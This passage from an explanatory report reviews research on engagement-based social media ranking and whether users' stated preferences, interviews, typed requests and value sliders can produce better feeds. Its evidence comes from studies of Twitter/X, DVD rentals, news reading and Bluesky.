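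Tweets picked by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. A standard deviation here is the typical spread of ratings among the chronological tweets. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. Readers also felt angrier, by 0.27, and slightly happier, by 0.12. The engagement-ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24, and people felt worse about the other side after reading them, by 0.17.

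The results on what people wanted to see are more mixed. Over all tweets, participants slightly preferred the ones the engagement ranking picked, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. The audit therefore shows that the ranking favoured political tweets that people said they wanted less, but not that it gave them a worse feed overall than sorting by time. Milli and colleagues add that, in Twitter's own experiments, engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Sorting by time is a weak baseline, since it uses no information about what a tweet contains. The engagement ranking was built to predict each user's behaviour and did only slightly better, which suggests that much of the extra time did not come from tweets people were glad to see.

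The researchers then built a feed from people's own answers. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated as 1 for "Yes", 0 for "Indifferent" and −1 for "No", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked one.

Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Readers got the calmer feed they had asked for partly by hearing less from people who disagreed with them. This side effect matters for premise 7 because a feed can suit each reader and still leave the electorate with less contact across party lines. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and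 the engagement-ranked one.

A small change to the rule avoided much of the problem. Many tweets had tied scores, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they instead favoured tied tweets without hostility towards opponents, the feed became far less hostile without showing readers more from their own side. The pool of tweets was also tiny, and engagement ranking had chosen about half of it. A platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side, and readers might welcome those.

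By the time Milli and colleagues published the audit in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Twitter had changed its name and much of how it ranked posts. The audit covered only two weeks, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The chronological feed was not a neutral baseline either, because recommendations influence whom people follow.

In a 2023 field experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched some users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, which raised their engagement and shifted their political opinions. Switching other users the opposite way had no comparable effect. This suggests that the effects of engagement ranking can persist after users turn it off.

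### What researchers have measured since

A newer study compares feeds with people's values instead of their opinions of individual posts. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X. Participants completed a survey based on a standard psychological list of 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). The researchers then compared each person's answers with the values expressed in two feeds, one of posts from accounts they followed and one selected by X's algorithm.

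Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan con los valores de ciertos usuarios* (2026) reports the results for participants recruited in September and October 2024. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 with the values the algorithm amplified. Neither correlation is strong, but one would expect the second to be positive if the ranking were learning what people care about.

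The researchers trace the mismatch to replies. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but replied more to posts that clashed with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet Infobae reports that X gave them up to 27 times the weight of likes, according to its technical documentation. The invented rant about parking reached the top of its feed in much the same way.

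That explanation may be incomplete. X amplified value-clashing posts more for Democrats than for Republicans, and 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) notes that the exact reason is unclear. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) suggests one possibility. In that audit, X's algorithmic feed showed more toxic, polarizing and political content than the chronological feed. It also amplified right-leaning content for users of every political leaning, by more than 22% for left-leaning users. The researchers interpret this as a general tilt in what X shows, not a response to individual tastes. If they are right, some of the mismatch in Epstein's data could come from that tilt instead of from misread replies, and better information about what each user wants would not necessarily remove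 it.

Values are also an indirect measure of what someone wants to read. For example, a person who cares about nature might want to see posts by people who would drill in a national park. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to testing explicit control, because its participants chose which values their feeds should promote. The order of posts in the resulting feeds was uncorrelated with the order in the engagement feeds. This kind of control would therefore change feeds a great deal, but not necessarily for the better. According to Stanford HAI, Epstein says his own team's tool for re-ranking by values is not a cure-all and could produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes.

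During the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). They used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility, then moved those posts up or down. This changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. People whose feeds showed these posts lower down spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. This drop in engagement matches the model's prediction for a cut in moreishness, but it was much smaller than the one-third in the worked example. Because the researchers chose the change, the experiment doesn't show how many users would have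 asked for it.

Most of this evidence comes from X, which is unusually easy to study because it has published ranking code and offers a chronological feed for comparison. Much of the evidence also concerns politics. People argue less with a cookery video than with a political post, so engagement may be a less misleading measure of what people want on Instagram or YouTube, or it may mislead through long viewing times instead of angry replies. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for political posts on X and much less certain for the short videos that most of the new control tools apply to.

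Even on X, the system has changed since these researchers collected most of their data. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X released new ranking code in January 2026, with an updated prediction model but the same additive scoring. In August, X published weights that cut a reply's weight from 13.5 to 5.0. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) also records Elon Musk's statement that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace the recommendation algorithm. If replies were the main cause of the mismatch, the lower weight should have reduced the mismatch for every user without anyone changing a setting. Researchers could test this by repeating Epstein's comparison on the new system.

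## Whether stated choices are a better guide

Engagement may often be a poor measure of what people want, but their own statements could be too. Premise 2 holds that where behaviour and stated wants diverge, the statements are the better guide. Sceptics object that stated choices are aspirational. People say they would like to watch a documentary, then put on a comedy. A recommender that followed their stated choices would fill their feeds with posts they aspire to read but scroll past.

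The objection matters for feeds because a user who changes a setting is always choosing for later. When the nurse asks over breakfast for less politics, she is choosing for the end of her next shift, when she will be tired. Researchers have long studied how choosing for now differs from choosing for later, and two of the best-known studies are about films.

### Films for tonight and films for later

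In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people make real choices between "highbrow" films, such as *Schindler's List*, and "lowbrow" ones, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson, 2010) reports that, from a list of 24 films, 66% of participants chose a lowbrow film for that night, 37% for a later date and 29% for a date later still. It also cites a study that found a similar pattern with food, in which 74% of people chose fruit over chocolate for the following week, but 70% chose chocolate to eat straight away.

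Laibson explains the reversal with a simple model in which people count an immediate benefit in full but multiply every later benefit by the same fraction, which he sets at one half. He supposes that the comedy gives 7 units of enjoyment on the night, while *Schindler's List* gives 4 on the night and 4 afterwards.

| Film | Benefit on the night | Benefit afterwards | How it looks when choosing for tonight | How it looks when choosing for next week |
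|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Four Weddings and a Funeral* | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| *Schindler's List* | 4 | 4 | 4 + ½ × 4 = 6 | ½ × (4 + 4) = 4 |

The viewer chooses the comedy for tonight and the drama for next week, although neither film has changed. The advance choice is better in this example because the drama's benefits add up to 8 and the comedy's to 7. But if she overestimates how much the drama will mean to her, and its later benefit is only 1, the drama's total is 5 and the comedy is the better choice. Read and colleagues observed choices rather than benefits, so their data cannot distinguish these cases. They ended by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want.

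Some of the highbrow choices may also have had little to do with aspiration. Read and colleagues found that people who chose several films at once picked a more varied set than people who chose one at a time. An app that asks users to list all their topics at once may likewise get a more varied list than they would choose evening by evening. Choosing something light also doesn't prove that a person lacks self-control. Ericson and Laibson point out that people can prioritize present enjoyment without being inconsistent over time.

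### Documentaries in the rental queue

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern among paying customers. They obtained four months of records, covering 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals, from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by mail. Each customer kept an ordered queue of films, held three discs at a time for as long as they liked, and received the next available film in the queue after returning one. The queue recorded which films people wanted to watch in future, and the return dates roughly indicated when they watched them.

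To measure how worthy each film was, the researchers had 145 American volunteers rate films as "should" films, which offer mainly long-term benefits, and as "want" films, which offer mainly short-term ones. They then used the ratings of 500 films, and features such as genre and age, to estimate scores for all 17,258 films in the catalogue.

Customers kept the worthier films slightly longer. They held a typical film for 12 days, and one that scored a standard deviation higher for about 2% longer. The catalogue's highest scorer, a 1942 war documentary called *Kokoda Frontline*, would stay in the same home about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. In 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other, customers returned the two in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the worthier film came first, and 11.3% when it came second. These figures understate the effect somewhat, since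 some customers had sent back one film before the next arrived.

A customer might keep a documentary on the shelf for the rare evening when she is in the mood for it, which would be sensible with a service that charges no late fees. Milkman and colleagues doubt this explanation because the gap shrank as customers gained experience, and sensible behaviour should not fade with practice. But customers might simply have become better at predicting their moods. In a separate survey of 121 people who had returned films out of order, 64.5% said the lighter film had been more appealing when it was time to watch one, and 31.4% said they had been saving the worthier one for the right mood.

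Experienced Quickflix customers watched worthy films with less delay. They also rented slightly more of them, though the increase was too small to be statistically reliable. If they had queued documentaries only to feel cultured, they would probably have stopped renting them. The Quickflix records therefore suggest that stated choices lean towards worthy films but are still a fairly good guide to what people will watch.

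Stated choices are harder to stick to in a feed than in a DVD queue. A Quickflix customer who had rented a documentary had at most two other rented discs to watch instead, whereas someone on Instagram can always swipe to something lighter. Morewedge (2024), in *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short*, observes that Netflix users put *Planet Earth* on their watch lists and then binge-watch *Bridgerton*, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

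### Four faults in a stated choice

The film studies are mostly about timing, which is only one reason a stated choice can be a poor guide. People can also give answers that flatter them, make up a preference on the spot, or choose differently depending on how the question is worded. Better design could reduce some of these problems more than others.

Sceptics usually object that people state preferences that flatter themselves. Someone asks for more long articles about climate change because a well-informed person would read them, and then ignores them. An audience, such as the one for a "Dear Algo" post on Threads, makes this worse, but people also like to think well of themselves in private. Requiring trade-offs therefore helps more than making requests private. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave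 participants ten coins to divide among eight posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. A coin put towards fact-checking could not be used for anything else. The researchers also avoided labels such as "divisive content", which make the respectable answer obvious.

Timing and mood can distort even a sincere request. A user who has read three grim stories on Monday may ask for no news at all and miss it by Thursday. Treating Monday's request as permanent would be a mistake, but a fixed expiry date like the one on Threads discards lasting preferences. Distortion from timing and mood is probably the easiest fault to reduce, since an app could instead repeat the question a few days later, at a different time of day, and keep the setting only if the user confirms it.

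Some answers don't reflect any existing preference. An app offers "ceramics" to a user who has never thought about ceramics, and she taps "more" because it sounds pleasant. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue that replacing behaviour with stated preferences doesn't solve the problem, because people often cannot explain what they prefer. They know that one plate of nachos is better than another without knowing how they reached that judgment. Three of these researchers also built the model in which engagement misleads a platform, so they are not especially inclined to trust clicks either. A "no opinion" button or a preview of the new feed might catch some invented answers. But no interface can elicit a preference that the user hasn't formed, and even people with firm preferences may describe them too vaguely for a recommender to follow.

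The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. People may say yes to "Would you like more educational videos?" but no to "Would you give up a third of your comedy clips for them?" Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each of a set of news articles and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. Among the articles the researchers' models picked as closest to people's ideals, the average rating was 65 for "ideally" and 52 for "actually". A company can test several wordings and discard the loaded ones, but it still has to decide whether to ask what people actually want or what they ideally want, because these are different things.

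Behaviour has similar faults. People may like a post because friends will see the like and think well of them. Clicks vary with the time of day and with which post the app puts at the top, and people often open an app from habit, without wanting to see anything in particular. Testing premise 2 therefore requires comparing stated choices with behaviour, because listing the faults of stated choices can't refute it.

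### Recommending what people ideally want

Khambatta and colleagues came close to running one. They first asked 898 people to give "actual" and "ideal" ratings to 52 social media posts of news articles, and to say how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. They then trained models to predict a person's actual and ideal ratings of ten articles from the "read now" and "save for later" answers on the other 42.

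The 6,488 participants in the preregistered main experiment gave "read now" and "save for later" answers for the 42 posts instead of rating their ideals, and the models predicted the rest. Each participant then received one of the ten remaining articles, either the one the models predicted they would actually want most, the one they would ideally want most, or a random one. Both kinds of personalized recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations would have differed.

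| Measure | Matched to actual preference | Matched to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart (out of 7) | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
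| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The data supported ten of the researchers' eleven predictions. People were less inclined to read the ideal article and enjoyed it less, but felt better off afterwards. The models were more likely to recommend an article on personal finance tips as someone's ideal and one about a paternity scandal as their actual preference. The gains were modest, at about 0.7 of a point for feeling better off and less than 0.2 for wanting to use the service again.

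Each person also read only one article, which the researchers had told them to assume would take about two minutes. Everyone had to read the recommended article, including the 60% in the ideal group who would have preferred a random one. The results were much the same for people who had chosen the recommended article and people who hadn't, so the requirement probably did not create the benefits. But reading one article of finance tips can't show whether someone would still be glad of a feed full of them a month later.

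A more serious problem is that nearly all the benefits are self-reported. A person who thinks she ought to read about pensions may also think she ought to feel better for having done so, and the wish to see herself favourably could inflate both answers. Willingness to pay would be a firmer test if participants had spent their own money, but they only named a price, and almost half of those in a pilot study named zero. The experiment shows that people's ideals agree with their later judgements, which is more than a sceptic might expect, but it can't show that both are right.

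The models behind the "actual" recommendations predicted what people said they actually wanted, so these recommendations weren't a true engagement ranking either, though they did draw more clicks. The researchers had also selected the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal ratings. Even so, the two models would have recommended the same article to about half of the 898 people in the training study. Among the other half, switching to the ideal article raised the average ideal rating by 15 points and lowered the actual rating by only 4. An ordinary feed might offer fewer chances to raise ideal ratings that much with so little loss in actual ratings.

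Nobody in the main experiment set a control, so the results bear most directly on using stated preferences as training data. Khambatta and colleagues suggest giving people more control over what a recommender optimizes, such as letting them ask for more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, but they did not test this.

### Feeds that young adults built for someone else

Kim and colleagues went further by having people arrange a whole feed. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would, and then divided ten coins among eight similar posts. They gave clearly more coins to high-quality sources, such as established news outlets and fact-checkers, but did not engage more with posts from those sources.

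Twenty participants then took part in hour-long interviews. Each chose one of three imagined people (a 24-year-old liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a 21-year-old conservative) and described the values that should guide that person's feed. They ranked or discarded 15 posts by those values, then compared the result with a ranking of the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook.

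The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top, and they resembled the engagement ranking even less than random orderings of the posts did. Their mix of political views was about as wide as the engagement feed's. In Milli's audit of Twitter, by contrast, readers saw less from their political opponents when the researchers re-ranked tweets by the readers' own answers. Kim's participants often valued balance for its own sake, and one put Fox News and CNN side by side. But they were choosing for an imagined reader, and balance may be easier to choose for someone else than for oneself.

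Arranging a feed for a persona is very different from using that feed yourself. The researchers used personas so that people would speak more freely than they might about their own habits, and they acknowledge that this took the answers further from everyday use. The method may make participants less likely to flatter themselves, but they end up saying what someone else ought to see rather than what they want. These can differ, since plenty of people who would pack an apple in a child's lunchbox eat crisps themselves. The participants also never had to return to these feeds at the end of the day, when they were tired.

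The study can't show how common the gap between words and behaviour is, because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have one. They also defined the gap broadly, counting any participant who engaged with a low-quality post after giving that kind of content one coin or none. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them a single coin, so one careless tap could be enough to count as a gap.

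Four of the twenty interviewees built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two of them were thinking as a company would and wanted to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. A recommender given only their stated aim could have served these two better than their own selection of posts.

### When to give words more weight than clicks

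Premise 2 may ask for more than user control needs. Stated choices can improve a feed even when they are the worse guide, as long as their errors differ from those of behaviour. Suppose a platform estimates how much a user values a post by combining what she says, s, with what her behaviour suggests, b:

estimate = w·s + (1 − w)·b

Here w is the weight on her words. If both measures are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate weight is:

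w = (average squared error of b) / (average squared error of s + average squared error of b)

Suppose the average squared error is 4 for a user's stated choices and 1 for her behaviour. The best weight on her stated choices is then 0.2, which gives a combined error of 0.8, lower than using behaviour alone. Weighting the two equally would give an error of 1.25, which is worse than ignoring her stated choices. A company therefore has to learn how reliable each measure is, and this may differ between users and between kinds of post.

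The formula fails when errors are consistently biased in one direction. People rate worthy posts too highly because doing so flatters their self-image, and they click on gripping posts too often because those posts leave them wanting more. Collecting more of the same data removes neither bias, so a platform has to judge which bias is likely to be larger and which mistake would do more harm.

A user's stated request should usually outweigh her clicks when she knows the content well, keeps making the same request, and would suffer more from seeing a post than from missing it. A woman who has had a miscarriage and asks not to see baby photographs meets all three conditions. If she pauses over one that slips through, she hasn't changed her mind. The case is weaker when the request reflects a new and flattering ambition, such as learning about opera. A platform could mix in a few opera clips and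 ask the user afterwards whether she was glad to have seen them. Her answer would be based on experience, though she might still exaggerate a little to flatter herself.

Behaviour deserves more weight in finding things that nobody would think to request, such as Morewedge's examples of a trip to Montenegro and a reality show about a restaurant. Behaviour also helps with fine distinctions, such as which of two cookery teachers a user prefers. For most of a feed, it is best to combine the two, using stated choices to set the subjects and limits and behaviour to help choose among the posts that fit. Morewedge favours such a blend and warns that tuning a recommender entirely to what people think they should want could kill demand. Schleef (2026) offers some experimental support for using what people report. Participants reported their preferences before receiving recommendations, and they made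 better choices with an algorithm that served those preferences than with a biased one. Schleef did not compare it with an algorithm trained on clicks.

Behaviour also becomes more informative over longer periods. Morewedge reports that when Meta limited Facebook notifications to the most relevant ones, visits fell at first but later recovered and grew. A platform that judged the change by the first week's clicks would have reversed it.

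The app could test the nurse's request for less politics in a similar way, by asking her once on a rested morning and once after a late shift. If she gives the same answer both times, that is good reason to trust the request over her forty minutes of watching arguments. If she wants fewer arguments only after late shifts, the app could hide them on those nights and leave her morning feed unchanged.

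## Whether people can describe the feed they want

Suppose the nurse tells the app she wants less politics, both on a rested morning and after a late shift. Her answer is sincere and stable, but it is too vague to determine whether the recommender should hide a stranger's rant about parking, a joke about a minister or a colleague's post about hospital pay. Premise 3 requires people to describe the feed they want precisely enough for a recommender to act on, and they might be unable to do that even if they would recognize the right feed at once.

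### What a short request leaves undecided

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty the articulation gap. People want custom feeds, but when they try to define one, they don't foresee the choices that would make it good or bad. A request for "funny posts", for example, doesn't settle whether sarcasm counts, how cruel a joke may be, whether political satire belongs, or whether the user prefers puns to long stories. The recommender still has to settle these questions, because it must either show or omit each post. One participant in their study asked for very funny, well-edited videos, then preferred a feed with more political satire to one whose comedy had little to do with the news, although the request hadn't indicated that preference.

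Two findings from psychology may explain the gap. People tend to believe they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step (the illusion of explanatory depth). They also plan for the case where everything goes well, so someone describing a food feed thinks of recipes but not advertisements. Habit probably adds to the problem, because people have learned from existing apps to think of a feed as a list of topics and blocked words, so they seldom mention tone or purpose.

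Librarians have long treated a reader's first question as provisional and kept asking until they learned what the reader needed. Popowski and colleagues used a language model to ask these follow-up questions.

### An interview before the feed

The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States through two crowdsourcing sites and paid each $11 for about 40 minutes. Everyone first chose a kind of feed and described it in their own words. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, then interviewed a randomly chosen half. The other half wrote a second description using written advice to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what they wanted to avoid.

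GPT-5 conducts the interview in three stages. The first covers purpose, such as whether posts should mainly offer practical advice, break news or entertain. The second covers relevance, including related subjects the participant may not have considered, such as restaurant gossip in a food feed. The last covers the quality of posts. Someone who wants humour, for example, might have to choose between playful teasing, sharper roasts with mild swearing, and anything as long as it is funny. After each answer, the participant marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential, and the model checks whether it has enough information to move on. Finally, it writes a specification that the participant can correct.

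Some of the missing details were basic. One participant wanted to know what was happening in "my community" without saying where that was, then specified northeast Ohio in reply to a question from the model. Another asked for sports news and got a feed full of soccer, but cared about American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

GPT-5 built one feed from each person's first description and another from the second, using up to 20,000 Bluesky posts. Participants saw the two feeds side by side without labels, rated the top twenty posts in each, and said which feed they preferred.

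| Preference | After the interview | After guided writing |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the second feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the feed from their first description | 29% | 28% |

The preference for the interview feed was statistically reliable, while guided writing gave no significant gain. (The published figures for guided writing add up to 98%.) Many people who wrote a second description changed so little that they could hardly tell their two feeds apart. Apparently, people needed specific questions with examples to react to, not just advice about what to consider.

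The interview closed only part of the gap, however. Slightly more than half of the people who took it either had no preference or preferred the feed from their first attempt. Interviewees liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, against 50% in the first one, and still disliked 22%, against 28%. The extra questions took more time, but interviewees reported about the same mental effort as the people who wrote alone, slightly less frustration, and more confidence that they had succeeded.

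More detail also made some feeds worse. A participant who wanted Star Wars posts got more of them from the first description than from the interview. The added requirements may have left too few matching posts. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one in a hundred of the 20,000 posts were about Star Wars, 200 would qualify. Four more requirements, each ruling out half of the remaining posts, would leave about twelve, too few for a twenty-post feed. The system would then have to fill out the feed with posts that had the right tone but the wrong subject. Other participants found their interview feeds repetitive. A larger pool of posts would ease the shortage, though not necessarily the repetition.

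The interview may also have changed how people judged posts. Interviewed participants rated even the feed from their first description lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that reflection made them more exacting, which could help them notice real faults or spoil a feed they would otherwise have enjoyed. Participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it.

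### From a sentence to a ranking

However good the description, a recommender that ranks by numbers can't use a sentence directly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, solve this by adding one term to the usual weighted sum:

new score(u, i, r) = score(u, i) + w·v(u, i, r)

Here r is the user's request, v(u, i, r) is an estimate of how satisfied user u would be with item i given that request, and w is the weight on the request. The difficulty lies in estimating v. A language model could judge every item against every request, but a platform with a billion posts would then need a billion judgements each time someone typed a sentence. The researchers avoid this by training a faster system to imitate the language model, using films as their test case:

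1. One language model invents requests that film viewers might make, from passing moods to permanent rules such as never recommending war films.
2. Another language model scores how well randomly chosen films match those requests, which produces 220,000 examples.
3. The researchers train two smaller models on the examples. One turns a user and a request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a film. Multiplying the two lists together, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives an approximation of the language model's score.
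4. The system computes the films' lists in advance. When a request arrives, it computes one new list, compares it with all the stored ones and adds the result to the ranking.

Because the comparison takes so little computation, a request can influence which items enter the pool as well as their order. The three invented posts from the start of this report show the effect on the ranking. Suppose the user asks for "things I can make or mend".

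| Post | Engagement score | Match with request (v) | New score if w = 0.2 | New score if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's rant about parking | 1.54 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| Guide to mending a puncture | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.38 | 1.74 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The guide ranks above the rant only when w exceeds 0.4, so a platform could understand the request perfectly and still show the rant first. In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues combined each film's positions in the two rankings because this worked better than combining its raw scores. They set w at 0.995 and describe the combination as an interpolation, so engagement presumably had almost no weight.

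Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films, tested the system. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the same filters plus typed requests. The order varied among participants.

| Rating out of 7 | Filters only | Filters and typed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Sense of control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
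| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |

All the differences except the one in effort were statistically significant, but with only 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate rise in effort. Participants marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with typed requests and 14% without, a difference that was also not significant.

Films are also an easy case. Letterboxd users tend to be enthusiasts who already have the vocabulary to describe films, and several described what they wanted by naming other films. A language model's training data probably includes a great deal about every well-known film, but the model has no information about a post from this morning beyond the post itself. One participant began with a detailed request, then decided she didn't want exactly that and made it vaguer.

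In a separate simulation, a language model tried to make one person's recommendations resemble another's by typing requests, checking the results and trying again up to three times. It removed roughly 30% to 45% of the difference that remained after the best combination of filters. Ordinary language can therefore convey a lot about taste, at least when the writer can see the target and never gets tired. Human users can't see the target and do get tired, which may help explain why they have difficulty describing the feed they want.

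### Correcting a feed instead of describing it

People may not need to describe a feed fully in advance if they can fix it as they read. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied this in *Pilot* with a tool that puts controls inside a live Bluesky feed. After trying an early version with seven participants, they asked ten people to try three versions in one session of about 75 minutes.

The simplest version offered only buttons for how often to show posts like the current one, so people couldn't say why they wanted more or fewer of them. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that the participant disliked art and design.

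The next version added keyword filters and typed requests, which a language model turned into rules. Most of the rules still matched literal words. A participant who wanted opinion articles pointed out that they rarely contain the word "opinion". Someone interested in quantum physics had the same trouble, because papers in the field seldom contain that phrase.

The fullest version could match posts by meaning. When one participant excluded a dietary term as a keyword, the feed emptied, and switching the rule to match by meaning restored it. People could also tap the topics and keywords inside a post, so a participant who saw a post about both Elon Musk and podcasts could ask for more of one and less of the other. They only have to recognize the part of a post that bothers them, which people are good at.

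Extra controls didn't consistently make the tool feel harder to use. Four participants found a simpler version more demanding than a richer one, largely because they couldn't tell whether their actions would work. But the number who said the controls interfered with reading rose from one to three to five across the versions. Participants usually noticed mistakes by reading the feed. The most common mistake was overshooting, as when someone who liked a few food posts then saw little else.

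Quick corrections can also create more work later. Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the work of clearing out old rules that no longer produce what the user wants. One participant expected to make the feed worse by pressing buttons hastily, then come back every couple of days to fix it.

Six of the ten people wanted more variety, balance or surprise, but none could ask for it directly. One liked the idea of the algorithm ignoring them about 10% of the time. Such requests concern the mix of posts, but all these systems, like Popowski's and Carroll's, score posts one at a time. Even a clear request for half science and half comedy would therefore fail.

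Goyal and colleagues did not measure how good the finished feeds were. All but three participants across both studies worked or studied in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so other people might have struggled more with the rules.

### Sliders for values

Sliders let people say what they want without having to put it into words. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tested 19 of them, one for each value on the psychological list that Epstein and colleagues used. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scores every post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum. With caring at 1, achievement at −0.5 and the rest at 0, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for achievement gets 3 points. A post boasting about a promotion that scores 1 for caring and 5 for achievement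 gets −1.5, so it ranks lower.

The researchers tested whether people could recognize the result. In the first experiment, 141 X users saw two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They picked the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Recognition varied a great deal between values. It was about 90% for caring but only 47% for avoiding upsetting other people.

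In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. A feed can match a user's settings without the user noticing, especially when the settings conflict. That makes correction difficult, because people who can't tell whether a slider has worked won't know which way to move it next. Recognizing the feed they designed also doesn't show that people like it.

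### Relying on a model to interpret the request

All these methods let a language model influence how the user's wishes are interpreted. In Popowski's study, GPT-5 asked the questions, suggested answers, wrote the specification and judged the posts. Participants often repeated its suggestions, sometimes copying and pasting them. Popowski and colleagues accept that people partly form their preferences during the interview. The 48% who preferred the resulting feed may therefore include both people who discovered what they wanted and people who adopted a suggestion that sounded reasonable. A company that profits from watch time could exploit this by suggesting gripping content more often.

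The model also has to apply contested words. One participant asked in two sentences for unbiased, reliable news. After the interview, the specification ran to about a page and penalized posts that urged readers to contact their political representatives. The participant may have been happy with that rule, but GPT-5 still decided which posts counted as partisan. Users never see the good posts that the model wrongly hides, so the only mistakes they can spot are unwanted posts that get through. Pilot partly guards against this by requiring a closer match to hide a post than to promote one. Pilot's language model proposes rules, which take effect only after the user accepts them.

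Matching posts accurately to requests doesn't close the articulation gap. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that combines how well a post matches the user's stated preferences with its predicted engagement. The paper reports 98.85% accuracy for the model that scores the match. If a user asked for funny posts but forgot to rule out cruel jokes, such a model could judge correctly whether every post was funny, and the feed could still be full of cruel jokes.

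Editable lists have a related weakness, which is that users who see an accurate list may not notice what is missing from it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's list of interests. Users judged about 88.5% of the interests they saw to be accurate. A separate test compared the model's first ten suggestions for each person with a list of interests that the person had confirmed and completed. About 81% of the suggestions were right, but the combined score for accuracy and coverage was 0.40 out of 1, which implies that the ten covered roughly a quarter of the person's interests. Coverage was low partly because ten entries can't cover a long list.

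### Longer trials in everyday use

Most of the evidence comes from single sessions, in which people rated a feed minutes after designing it. They might tire of it within a week, and none of these studies checked whether they were later glad they had spent time on it. Field trials come closer to ordinary use, though the independent ones are small. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2025) followed 15 Bluesky users for several weeks as they built feeds in plain language. Participants felt more in control and found relevant posts, but the feeds took more effort to build and raised their expectations. Some enjoyed the work, while others found it mentally taxing.

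Meta has tested its system on a far larger scale. Xu and colleagues report that the system improved the feed's relevance and users' sentiment in experiments on live traffic. However, Meta was measuring its own product, and sentiment could have improved partly because users liked having a say.

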